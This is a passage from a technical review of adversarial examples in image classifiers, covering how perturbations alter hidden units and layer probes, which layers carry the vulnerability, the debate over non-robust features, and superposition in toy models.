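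Similar changes occur in hidden units. Xu and colleagues treated each channel of a ResNet-152 as a unit and used network dissection, which compares the image areas where a unit responds most strongly with areas that people have labelled as, say, "lamp" or "orange". When an attack changed the classification from "table lamp" to "studio couch", a lamp unit in a late layer responded less and a sofa unit responded more. When another attack changed "airliner" to "seashore", an airplane unit responded less and a beach unit responded more. In an early layer, a unit for the colour blue responded to both versions of the airliner photograph, which makes sense because sky and sea are both blue.

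These pairs are selected illustrations, but Xu and colleagues also ran a statistical test. They ranked the units in a layer by how much an attack changed the area of their response, then checked how well the most sensitive units matched concepts that people can name. In most of the layers and group sizes they tried, the sensitive units matched better than randomly chosen ones (p < 0.05), and the link was stronger in late layers.

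The units' names only loosely describe what they respond to, though. Xu and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if the overlap between its response area and the labelled area was more than 4% of their combined area, so a "lamp" unit may respond to many things besides lamps. They also suggest switching off sensitive units associated with the target label, which improved robustness in a preliminary test but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. But a defender who doesn't know the target would first have to guess it.

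### Do object detectors still detect objects?

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) studied what high-level neurons respond to in adversarial images as well as ordinary ones. They made ten adversarial versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, aimed at the ten classes to which AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 assigned the lowest probabilities. Each version had to fool all three networks. For each neuron, they then found the 1% of ordinary images and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most.

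On ordinary photographs, one neuron in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 appeared to detect bird heads. On adversarial images, it responded to various objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not to perturbed photographs of real birds. Dong and colleagues concluded that such neurons respond to recurring patches that help distinguish the classes, and do not truly detect objects or parts.

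To test this beyond single examples, they needed a score for how specific a neuron is. Let $p_i$ be the share of class $i$ among the ordinary images that most activate the neuron. The score is

$$\mathrm{LC} = \sum_{i,j} p_i \, p_j \, e^{-d_{ij}^2/2},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two class names in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A neuron that responds to a single class scores 1. If its images split evenly between two classes at distance 2, it scores 0.57, and at distance 4 it scores 0.50.

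Dong and colleagues compared the classes each neuron preferred on ordinary images with the true and target classes of the adversarial images that activated it most. The higher a neuron's score, the less its preferred classes matched the true classes and the more they matched the target classes. This weakens the case for a defence that relies on abstract features, because the neurons that look most like object detectors were the ones whose responses followed the attacker's label. However, the comparison pools neurons from all convolutional layers, and high-scoring neurons tend to be near the output, so it can't separate the effect of being abstract from the effect of being close to the logits under attack.

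The perturbations also moved whole activation vectors. Dong and colleagues calculated two ratios for each adversarial image, using distances between activations in the last convolutional layer. The first is the image's average distance from ordinary images of its original class, divided by the average distance among those images. The second is its average distance from images of the target class, divided by the usual distance between the two classes.

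| Network | Distance from original class (1 = typical member) | Distance from target class (1 = typical image of original class) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 |

The attacked images ended up 20–27% closer to the target class than images of the original class normally are. In AlexNet, they were still almost as close to their original class as ordinary images of that class are. The attack therefore did not replace one class's activations with another's, even this close to the output. It penalized the ℓ2 size of the perturbation instead of setting a fixed budget, so these figures don't apply directly to attacks at 8/255.

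### A linear probe at every layer

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, measured how far back from the output an attack's effect on classification extends. They took a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with linear probes, apparently training only the probes and freezing the rest of the network. Each probe computes ten class scores from all the activations of one layer.

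They first attacked the full classifier with 128 perturbations at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On ordinary images, the probes became more accurate from layer to layer. On attacked images, nearly all the probes were only slightly less accurate than before, and accuracy collapsed only in the last few layers. The probes also gave the attacker's target class a low probability until the very last layers. For example, when the full classifier labelled a dog as a car, the probes at most layers still labelled it a dog.

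This looks like the stability that a defence based on internal features would need. Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought it could help detect altered images and support a defence in which the layers vote. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) later re-examined the voting defence.

In the next experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead computed pixel perturbations against the probe at one chosen layer, at the same budget, with 512 attacks for each of layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53. Accuracy at the chosen layer fell to 0% every time. Whether that layer was early, middle or late, layers in the other two groups mostly kept their accuracy. They call this adversarial layer de-correlation.

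So the middle layers kept the right answer when the attack did not target them, but they gave no protection once the attacker used those layers' gradients, even though the perturbations were no larger.

These probes predict whole classes, which limits what they can show about individual features. A middle-layer probe may still predict "dog" from fur texture or a grassy background when a unit for dog ears has stopped responding. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ask whether a car altered to look like a tortoise has the internal features of wheels or of a shell. Class probes can't settle this, because they only show which label the activations support.

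### Where the weakness starts

*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) found that adversarially retraining the last few layers failed to repair the network. This suggests that the weakness does not lie in those layers, even though most layers resist an attack on the final output.

One study divided VGG and ResNet classifiers into six modules, trained each network in full, then reset some modules and retrained only those while the others stayed frozen. It used adversarial retraining on ordinary networks and ordinary retraining on adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 200 steps of PGD for testing, retraining the early modules on attacked images made an ordinary network much more robust, but retraining only the late modules did not. Ordinary retraining of the first two modules removed the robustness of an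 adversarially trained network and had little effect on its clean accuracy.

In a finer-grained experiment on ResNet-18, the gains accumulated over the first seven layers and then levelled off. Siddiqui and Breuel also tried every combination of modules, and robustness still depended on the early ones. They concluded that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness.

Siddiqui and Breuel found that the middle modules of a ResNet-50 also mattered on ImageNet, which weakens their claim. They suggest that this is partly because most of the network's weights lie in its later modules. This experiment also used a one-step form of adversarial training that needs less computation.

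Similar experiments by Bakiskan and colleagues give a further reason to doubt the word "sufficient". They used CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet and a VGG network. In one version, they trained a whole network adversarially, froze its early layers, and retrained the later layers from scratch on ordinary images. Resetting layers can itself change a network's robustness, so they did the same to networks without adversarial training for comparison.

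When only the first quarter of the ResNet had adversarial training, accuracy under attack did not improve, but the loss under attack fell because the network was less confident in its wrong answers. In the paper's two-class example, the network is wrong whether it gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 or 0.01, but the cross-entropy loss is 0.71 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. Measured by loss, every layer contributed, and the early layers contributed most.

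Other work also points to the early layers. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) adds adversarial noise to hidden layers during training. In a VGG-16 network, the shallow layers mattered more for robustness than the deep ones, and adding noise to more layers did not steadily increase robustness. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a robust part of a network guarantees that the remaining layers are robust if each later layer depends on that part strongly enough. Without that dependence, a later layer can rely on some small, fragile component of its input and lose the robustness of the layers before it.

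Siddiqui and Breuel also sampled vectors of channel activations from 1,000 images and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. In a ResNet-50, vectors from ordinary and attacked images already formed noticeably different distributions after the first block, and the two hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, they largely coincided.

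This result can be consistent with the finding of Cianfarani and colleagues that early layers hardly change under attack, because CKA and t-SNE are sensitive to different changes. If an attack shifted every image's activations by the same vector, the centring step in CKA would remove the shift and the score would stay at 1, but the t-SNE map could still show clean and attacked images as two separate clouds. Maps of this kind can also exaggerate gaps, although Siddiqui and Breuel got consistent results from two other mapping methods.

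Siddiqui and Breuel argue that attacked images produce new activation patterns instead of imitating those of another class. That is compatible with the promoted sofa unit and with the distances in Dong and colleagues' table. An attack can move activations towards the target class in the directions that affect the logit, and in all other directions move them to values that no ordinary photograph would produce.

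### How much blame belongs to a layer?

Retraining experiments measure what a layer contributes after training has changed it. A more direct approach is to take the layer as it is and ask how robust the best possible classifier built on its activations could be. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, start from an earlier method of this kind by Bhagoji and colleagues. It treats the first layers of a network as a feature extractor $g$ and looks for two images of different classes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that small perturbations can make identical after those layers:

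$$g(x_1 + \delta_1) = g(x_2 + \delta_2).$$

If such perturbations exist within the budget, no classifier that receives only the output of $g$ can label both images correctly. The size of the smallest such pair of perturbations therefore limits the robust accuracy of any classifier built on $g$.

The method gives no useful answer for most layers of a convolutional network. If a layer loses no information, two images have equal outputs only when the images are identical. The method then counts the layer as perfectly robust, because a later layer could in principle reverse whatever it did. It attributes all vulnerability to layers that reduce the number of dimensions, but the middle layers of these networks usually have many more dimensions than the image. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, while a layer with 64 channels at full resolution has 65,536 activations.

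A layer can preserve all information and still be a poor basis for a robust classifier. For example, a layer could copy the whole image but multiply a faint stripe pattern by 1,000. A later layer could reverse this by dividing by 1,000, but an ordinary classifier trained on these activations may well rely on the stripes. Wang and Cullina address this by following the layer with a random linear projection to fewer dimensions, then measuring the distance as before. In the stripe example, a projection to a single number would depend almost entirely on the stripes, so a tiny change to them could make two very different photographs collide. The earlier method would give this layer a perfect score, but the new one would penalize it for amplifying the stripes.

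In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiment, an attacker could reduce the accuracy of one particular linear probe at each layer to 0%, but other classifiers built on the same activations might not fail. A probe on an early layer of a ResNet152 may have about 800,000 inputs when the image measures 224 by 224 pixels. Small effects can add up across those inputs as they did across pixels in the linear example, so some of the weakness may lie in the probe's weights.

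### Why an undisturbed layer can still be weak

The probe results and the retraining results are consistent because a layer's activations can change without changing the label a probe derives from them. In a network without shortcut connections, everything after a given layer depends only on that layer's output, so the final label could not change if the attack left that output exactly as it was. In a ResNet, the same holds at the end of each block, where the shortcut connection rejoins the main path. So when the classifier's label changes but a middle-layer probe's label does not, the middle activations have changed in directions that have little effect on the probe and a large effect on the later layers.

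Gradients explain how this happens. Let $g_{out}$ be the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the classifier's score for the true class minus its score for the target. Let $g_l$ be the same gradient for the probe at layer $l$. An attacker who takes the step $\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{out})$ changes the two scores by approximately

$$-\varepsilon \sum_i |g_{out,i}| \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\varepsilon \sum_i g_{l,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{out,i}).$$

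The classifier's terms all have the same sign, so they add up. If the signs of the two gradients are unrelated, the probe's terms largely cancel, as they did for random changes in the earlier linear example. The probe's terms would add up if the attacker used the sign of $g_l$ instead.

Real networks are not this linear, and gradients at different depths are probably partly aligned. Still, the calculation shows that the probes could keep their accuracy under an attack on the output, even if none of them is robust, as long as their gradients point in different directions from the classifier's. The objective in the first experiment did not include the middle probes, so the attack did not have to change their predictions.

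The early layers' role fits this explanation. A perturbation can pass through them without yet disturbing the class information that a probe finds, and later layers then amplify it. Adversarial training of the early layers would reduce the perturbation before later layers amplify it. The retraining results are consistent with this, and so is the higher similarity between ordinary and attacked activations in adversarially trained networks, but neither finding isolates the mechanism.

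### Attacks aimed at hidden features

An attacker can also change a network's output by targeting its hidden features. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, trained a small classifier on the activations of one hidden layer, then ran PGD to raise that classifier's loss, ignoring the network's own output. They tested this on photographs of aeroplanes, targeting the 17th convolutional layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The differences between the original and attacked activations grew in later layers, and the network mislabelled the images.

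Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that attacks on a middle layer mostly did not affect the probes on late layers, so the two experiments gave different results for how far the damage spreads. Training may explain this. Yu and colleagues attacked a network trained end to end on CIFAR-10, whose later layers presumably depend on the same middle-layer features that predict the class. In the other experiment, a CIFAR-10 probe may have relied on directions that the later layers of an ImageNet network hardly used. But the networks, attacks and measurements all differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. In either case, a defender can't assume that an attack on one layer will affect only that layer.

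Yu and colleagues then applied the hidden-layer attack to seven defences that had reported high accuracy under PGD. Perturbations computed against a single hidden block, sometimes an early one, often changed the final label too, which lowered the defences' accuracy. The full LAFEAT attack computes its gradient steps from both the hidden features and the network's output. Yu and colleagues suggest that a defence can make the final loss nearly flat around an image while its hidden features still change sharply with the pixels. An attack on a hidden layer could then get around this form of gradient masking.

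Hidden layers can also help an attacker who doesn't know the target model's weights. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, 2019) adjusts an existing adversarial example to produce a larger change at one chosen layer of a substitute model. The adjusted images fool other models more often, and the attacker can choose a suitable layer without knowing anything about those models.

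## Do perturbations exploit real but brittle patterns in the data?

Measurements of activations show where in a network a perturbation takes effect, but not why the network responds so strongly to changes that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced this weakness to the training data. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, that networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and that attacks work by overwriting them. On this account, a dog photograph that a network labels "ostrich" after an attack may contain a real sign of ostriches that a person wouldn't notice.

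### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$ for every image:

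$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but loses its correlation with the label, or has it reversed, under attack.

Suppose two classes of image differ in brightness and in the strength of a faint stripe pattern. Brightness averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Stripe strength averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Brightness then has a correlation of 0.71 with the label, and stripe strength has one of 0.89. An attacker who can shift both measurements by 0.04 lowers the brightness figure only to 0.68, but changes the stripe figure to −0.89.

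If the two measurements are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Brightness gets a weight of 1 and the stripes get a weight of 200. This classifier correctly labels 99% of ordinary images but only 9% of attacked ones. A classifier that ignores the stripes correctly labels 84% of ordinary images and 83% of attacked ones. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on ordinary images, so it favours the fragile classifier.

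For normally distributed data of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues proved that a classifier trained with a slightly simplified form of adversarial training learns the correct means but overestimates the variances. This overestimate reduces the weight on faint, reliable patterns the most.

### Images rebuilt from robust features

To test the account on real photographs, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They began with an adversarially trained network and wrote $g(x)$ for the activations of its penultimate layer. For each training image $x$, they took another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent to solve

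$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

They gave the resulting image $x_r$ the label of $x$, so the features that the robust network uses should predict the label as well as before. Anything else in the image comes from the random starting photograph, which is unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
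|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on images from the robust network gained some robustness without adversarial training of its own. Its architecture and training method were ordinary, so the robustness must have come from the change in the data.

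Later tests found less robustness at the usual budgets. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, but 12.37% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found 2.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, against 61.6% for a network with adversarial training. Changing the images in this way is therefore no substitute for adversarial training.

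### Learning from wrongly labelled images

In the better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels all look wrong. They chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, ran 100 steps of targeted PGD against an ordinary network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and stored the perturbed image with the target class as its label. They drew the targets at random in one version and used the next class on the list in the other, so that birds were labeled "cat" and cats were labeled "deer". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unperturbed photographs with the correct labels.

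In the version with fixed targets, every training image of a bird is labelled "cat", and every image of a cat is labelled "deer". Someone who learned the labels from what is visible in these images would call a real cat a deer and score close to 0% on the test. The new network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. Only 16.2% of its answers matched the shifted labels.

The training set contained no cat picture labelled "cat". Only the perturbation connected the bird pictures labelled "cat" with real cats, so it must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary cat photographs. If the attack had only exploited an accident in the first network's weights, the new network could still have learned to recognise the perturbation, but this would not have helped it recognise unperturbed cats.

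A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues also made perturbations against an adversarially trained network. These rarely changed that network's answer and carried little information about the target. The new network then learned the visible content instead, and 5.8% of its answers matched the true labels while 65.5% matched the shifted ones.

With random targets, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

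The result could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If the patterns belong to the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, so an attack on one network should affect the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with fixed targets. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

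### The Distill discussion

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on this work, with replies. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), questioned the version with random targets. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. The attack can't reverse the feature's sign, but can push its value slightly towards the target class. Because the targets are random, the feature's original values are unrelated to the new labels, so even this small push creates a correlation that a network can learn.

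Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features and got 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features explain at least part of the result. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but the original paper reports that figure for ImageNet and 63.3% for CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance. The robust features point to the wrong class in that version, so leakage can't account for the 43.7% total. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) said in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this was one of the main reasons for including the fixed-target version.

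Eric Wallace suggested in a comment that the new network might be copying the old one (distillation). Engstrom and colleagues replied that it could not be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. If it is copying features, as their account predicts, those features must be useful for classifying clean photographs, because the new network scores well on them.

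Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also succeed without any such features. The method trains ten more networks $f_i$ on the same task and looks for a perturbation that fools the target network $f$ but leaves the others correct, by minimising

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i[L(f_i, x, y)].$$

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on the new perturbed images matched the true labels of clean images 2.5% of the time and the shifted labels 75.9% of the time. It had therefore learned mainly from the visible content of the training images and little from the perturbations.

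Nakkiran also built a dataset in which brittle patterns can't be the cause of adversarial vulnerability. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But after a ResNet18 had memorised the wrong labels in training, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

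Engstrom and colleagues accepted these examples. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the "bugs" would not remove the ones that do. They also pointed out that the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones a new network couldn't learn from, as their explanation of transfer predicts.

One of their replies, that networks trained on the relabelled images follow the brittle patterns more than the visible content, is less convincing. They cited the 43.7% and 16.2% above, but Nakkiran's run with ordinary PGD at 8/255 reversed the order, with 23.7% of answers matching the true labels and 40.4% the shifted ones. Which signal dominates evidently depends on the attack and the training set-up. The finding that networks can learn from the brittle patterns at all is better supported.

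The formal definition also drew criticism from Nakkiran, who called it vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For example, a large multiple of some pattern that never varies in the data can be added to a robust feature such as brightness. On real images the sum is as useful as brightness, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) describes a similar construction. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows it, but argued that the experiment rules it out, because an attack would reverse only the added pattern, which predicts nothing. The new network would then associate brightness with the wrong class and fail on clean images.

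### How many attacks use shared patterns?

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, so Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights. They compared the average output $\tilde f$ of these four on the original image and on the attacked one:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho}$$

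Here $JS$ is a distance between two sets of class probabilities, and $\rho$ is its average value for pairs of ordinary images from the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack changed the other networks' output about as much as replacing the image with one of the target class. A score near 0 means the attack affected only the network under attack. Crawford and colleagues call such an attack an adversarial bug. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10.

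| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on an ordinary network also disturbed the other four networks. Bugs were common for an ordinary network only at smaller budgets, such as 3/255, where the attacks already cut its accuracy to 3.7%.

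The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it left the average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change the shared features at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

The score measures agreement between networks, which need not come from the data. Networks with the same design might share a weakness because of that design, but Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three quite different architectures, so design can't be the whole reason. Alternatively, perturbations might work through interference between useful features, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. This could also explain why networks learn from relabelled images.

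### Are the patterns real features?

Li and colleagues objected that predicting a label is too weak a test of whether a feature is real. If someone stamped a meaningless mark on every training photograph of a cat, the mark would predict "cat" even though it has nothing to do with cats. They argued that a real feature should also help a network that learns without labels, and tried three ways of learning without them: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained networks on images rebuilt from a robust or an ordinary network, then fitted a linear probe to classify photographs. They scored each result by dividing the probe's accuracy by its accuracy when the network was trained on natural images.

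On CIFAR-10, the images with robust features scored at least 0.791 with every training method, including training with labels. The images with non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the non-robust images scored 0.645 with labels, but no more than 0.141 when the network learned by matching copies or removing noise. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same architecture.

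Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. This narrows the original claim but does not refute it, because the patterns still predict the labels, and a classifier trained on labels learns whatever predicts them. The result counts against the idea that the patterns are a rich description of the image that people happen not to see.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many brittle patterns are small pieces of larger patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. They trained networks on relabelled images, where only non-robust features should help, and tested them on images rebuilt from a robust network, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance on the test images.

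With random targets, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21% to 23%, about twice chance, though leakage may explain some of this. With fixed targets it was 11% to 14%, barely above chance, but this network had learned to associate visible features with the wrong labels, so without any overlap it should have scored below 10%. The evidence was clearer on the nine ImageNet classes, where a network trained with fixed targets scored 22% to 24% against a chance level of 11%. Springer and colleagues describe the two kinds of feature as entangled.

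Entanglement would explain why networks trained on the rebuilt "robust" images are so weak at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues found that over 90% of successful attacks on such a network changed features it shared with similar networks, so bugs were not the main cause. When they used this network to rebuild the images again, the results looked like those from an ordinary network, so it had apparently learned brittle features from images that were supposed to have none. If a cat's face consists of many small predictive details, a network can learn those details from a picture of the face and still be easy to fool.

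### Why ordinary training doesn't favour ears

The training objective is the first obstacle to a defence based on abstract features. The ordinary loss treats the shape of an ear and a faint texture the same if they predict "dog" equally well. A network that used only the ear would be less accurate on its training photographs, so training pushes it to use both.

That loss of accuracy can be large for medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five datasets. On tissue images with nine classes, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from leakage, because the targets were random.

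On unaltered tissue images, an ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. When Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or altered them in other ways, the ordinary network's average score fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained network's to 45.78%. Adversarial training had this kind of advantage on four of the five datasets. A hospital whose scanner always produced images like the training set would still have reason to prefer the ordinary network.

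Selecting the abstract features after ordinary training may not help, because a unit that responds to dogs' faces can compute its response from brittle details of the face. Dong and colleagues studied a bird-head neuron that also responded to perturbed images of other objects, which would fit this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues similarly concluded that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, explaining its decisions in terms of ears and muzzles will leave out part of what it uses. They argued that developers who want a network to rely on features people recognise have to build that preference into its training.

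## Do perturbations exploit features that share dimensions?

A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but a network that recognises a thousand kinds of object probably uses many more features than that. If it stores them in superposition, their directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. An attacker could then alter the reading of an ear feature, for example, by slightly changing dozens of unrelated features whose directions overlap with it. Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability to brittle patterns in the data, whereas under superposition the weakness would lie in how the network stores its features, including the ones people recognise.

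As before, write a layer's activations as $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, now with every direction $v_i$ scaled to length 1. The simplest way to read feature $j$ is to take the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the amount of feature $j$ in the image. The sum is interference from the other features. Each contributes its amount multiplied by its overlap with $v_j$, the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

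In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed why training might produce such overlaps. They trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

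In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, while the other pairs overlap by −0.81. If one feature is present at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81, although all four are absent. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones. An absent feature whose neighbours are both present reads 0.62, which is too large for the bias to cancel, but any two given features occur together in only 1% of inputs. On ordinary data, the network therefore represents three extra features and makes only occasional errors, but an attacker can create the rare combinations on purpose.

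### How small overlaps add up

Suppose 100 features of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, meaning that for any direction, its squared overlaps with all 100 features add up to 100/20 = 5. A feature's overlap with itself accounts for 1 of the 5, so its squared overlaps with the other 99 add up to 4. If these overlaps are similar in size, each is about √(4/99) ≈ 0.2.

Suppose an attacker changes the feature amounts by a vector $d$ with ℓ2 length $\varepsilon$. The reading of feature $j$ changes by $\sum_i d_i (v_j^\top v_i)$, which is largest when each $d_i$ is proportional to the overlap $v_j^\top v_i$. The largest change is √5 × ε, or about 2.2ε. If the features were perpendicular, the largest change would be ε, from changing feature $j$ itself. Because the features overlap, an attacker can move the reading of feature $j$ by 2ε by changing only the other 99 features.

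An ℓ∞ budget can make the difference much larger, because the attacker can change every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ instead of dividing a fixed length among them. The reading then moves by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of all the overlaps. With 99 overlaps of 0.2, that is about 21 times as far as with perpendicular features. The factor is smaller if a few large overlaps make up most of the total, but it can't be less than 5, because no overlap exceeds 1, so each is at least as large as its square.

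These factors apply to the reading before any threshold. A negative bias blocks interference up to some amount, so an attack has no effect until its interference exceeds that amount. The calculation also assumes the attacker can set the feature amounts directly. A real attacker can only change pixels, and the earlier layers determine which combinations of features a small pixel change can produce. Gorton and Lewis point out that those layers may also help the attacker, since the spurious features of one layer are inputs to the next, where they can cause further interference.

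The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, with features in place of pixels. Superposition adds a reason for the small weights to exist. A dog classifier doesn't need a weight that links "grass" to "ear", but it will have one if the two directions are not perpendicular.

### Controlling superposition in toy models

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the inputs are the feature amounts themselves, so they could measure all of this exactly. The network computes

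$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where $W$ has one column per feature, and training rewards it for making $x'$ match $x$. Row $i$ of $W^\top W$ has a number near 1 for feature $i$ and the overlaps everywhere else. The most damaging ℓ2 attack on output $i$ follows that row, as in the example above.

Elhage and colleagues used this formula because gradient attacks worked badly. On very sparse inputs, the output ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and gave no gradient, a form of gradient masking. With attacks a tenth as long as the average input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The worked example suggests why, because the square of its worst ℓ2 change equals the number of features per dimension, so damage measured as squared error should rise with that number.

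They also tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input. They hesitated to say how far any of this applies to real networks, since there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models on data where the chance of a feature being present ranged from 100% down to 10%. Models trained on sparser data had more superposition, and a one-step gradient attack increased their error more. However, vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing the sparsity also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to pass through.

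They then varied robustness instead, by training new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones, and the ordinary models they examined had about twice as much interference between features. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the amount of superposition doesn't fully determine robustness, even in a toy model. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

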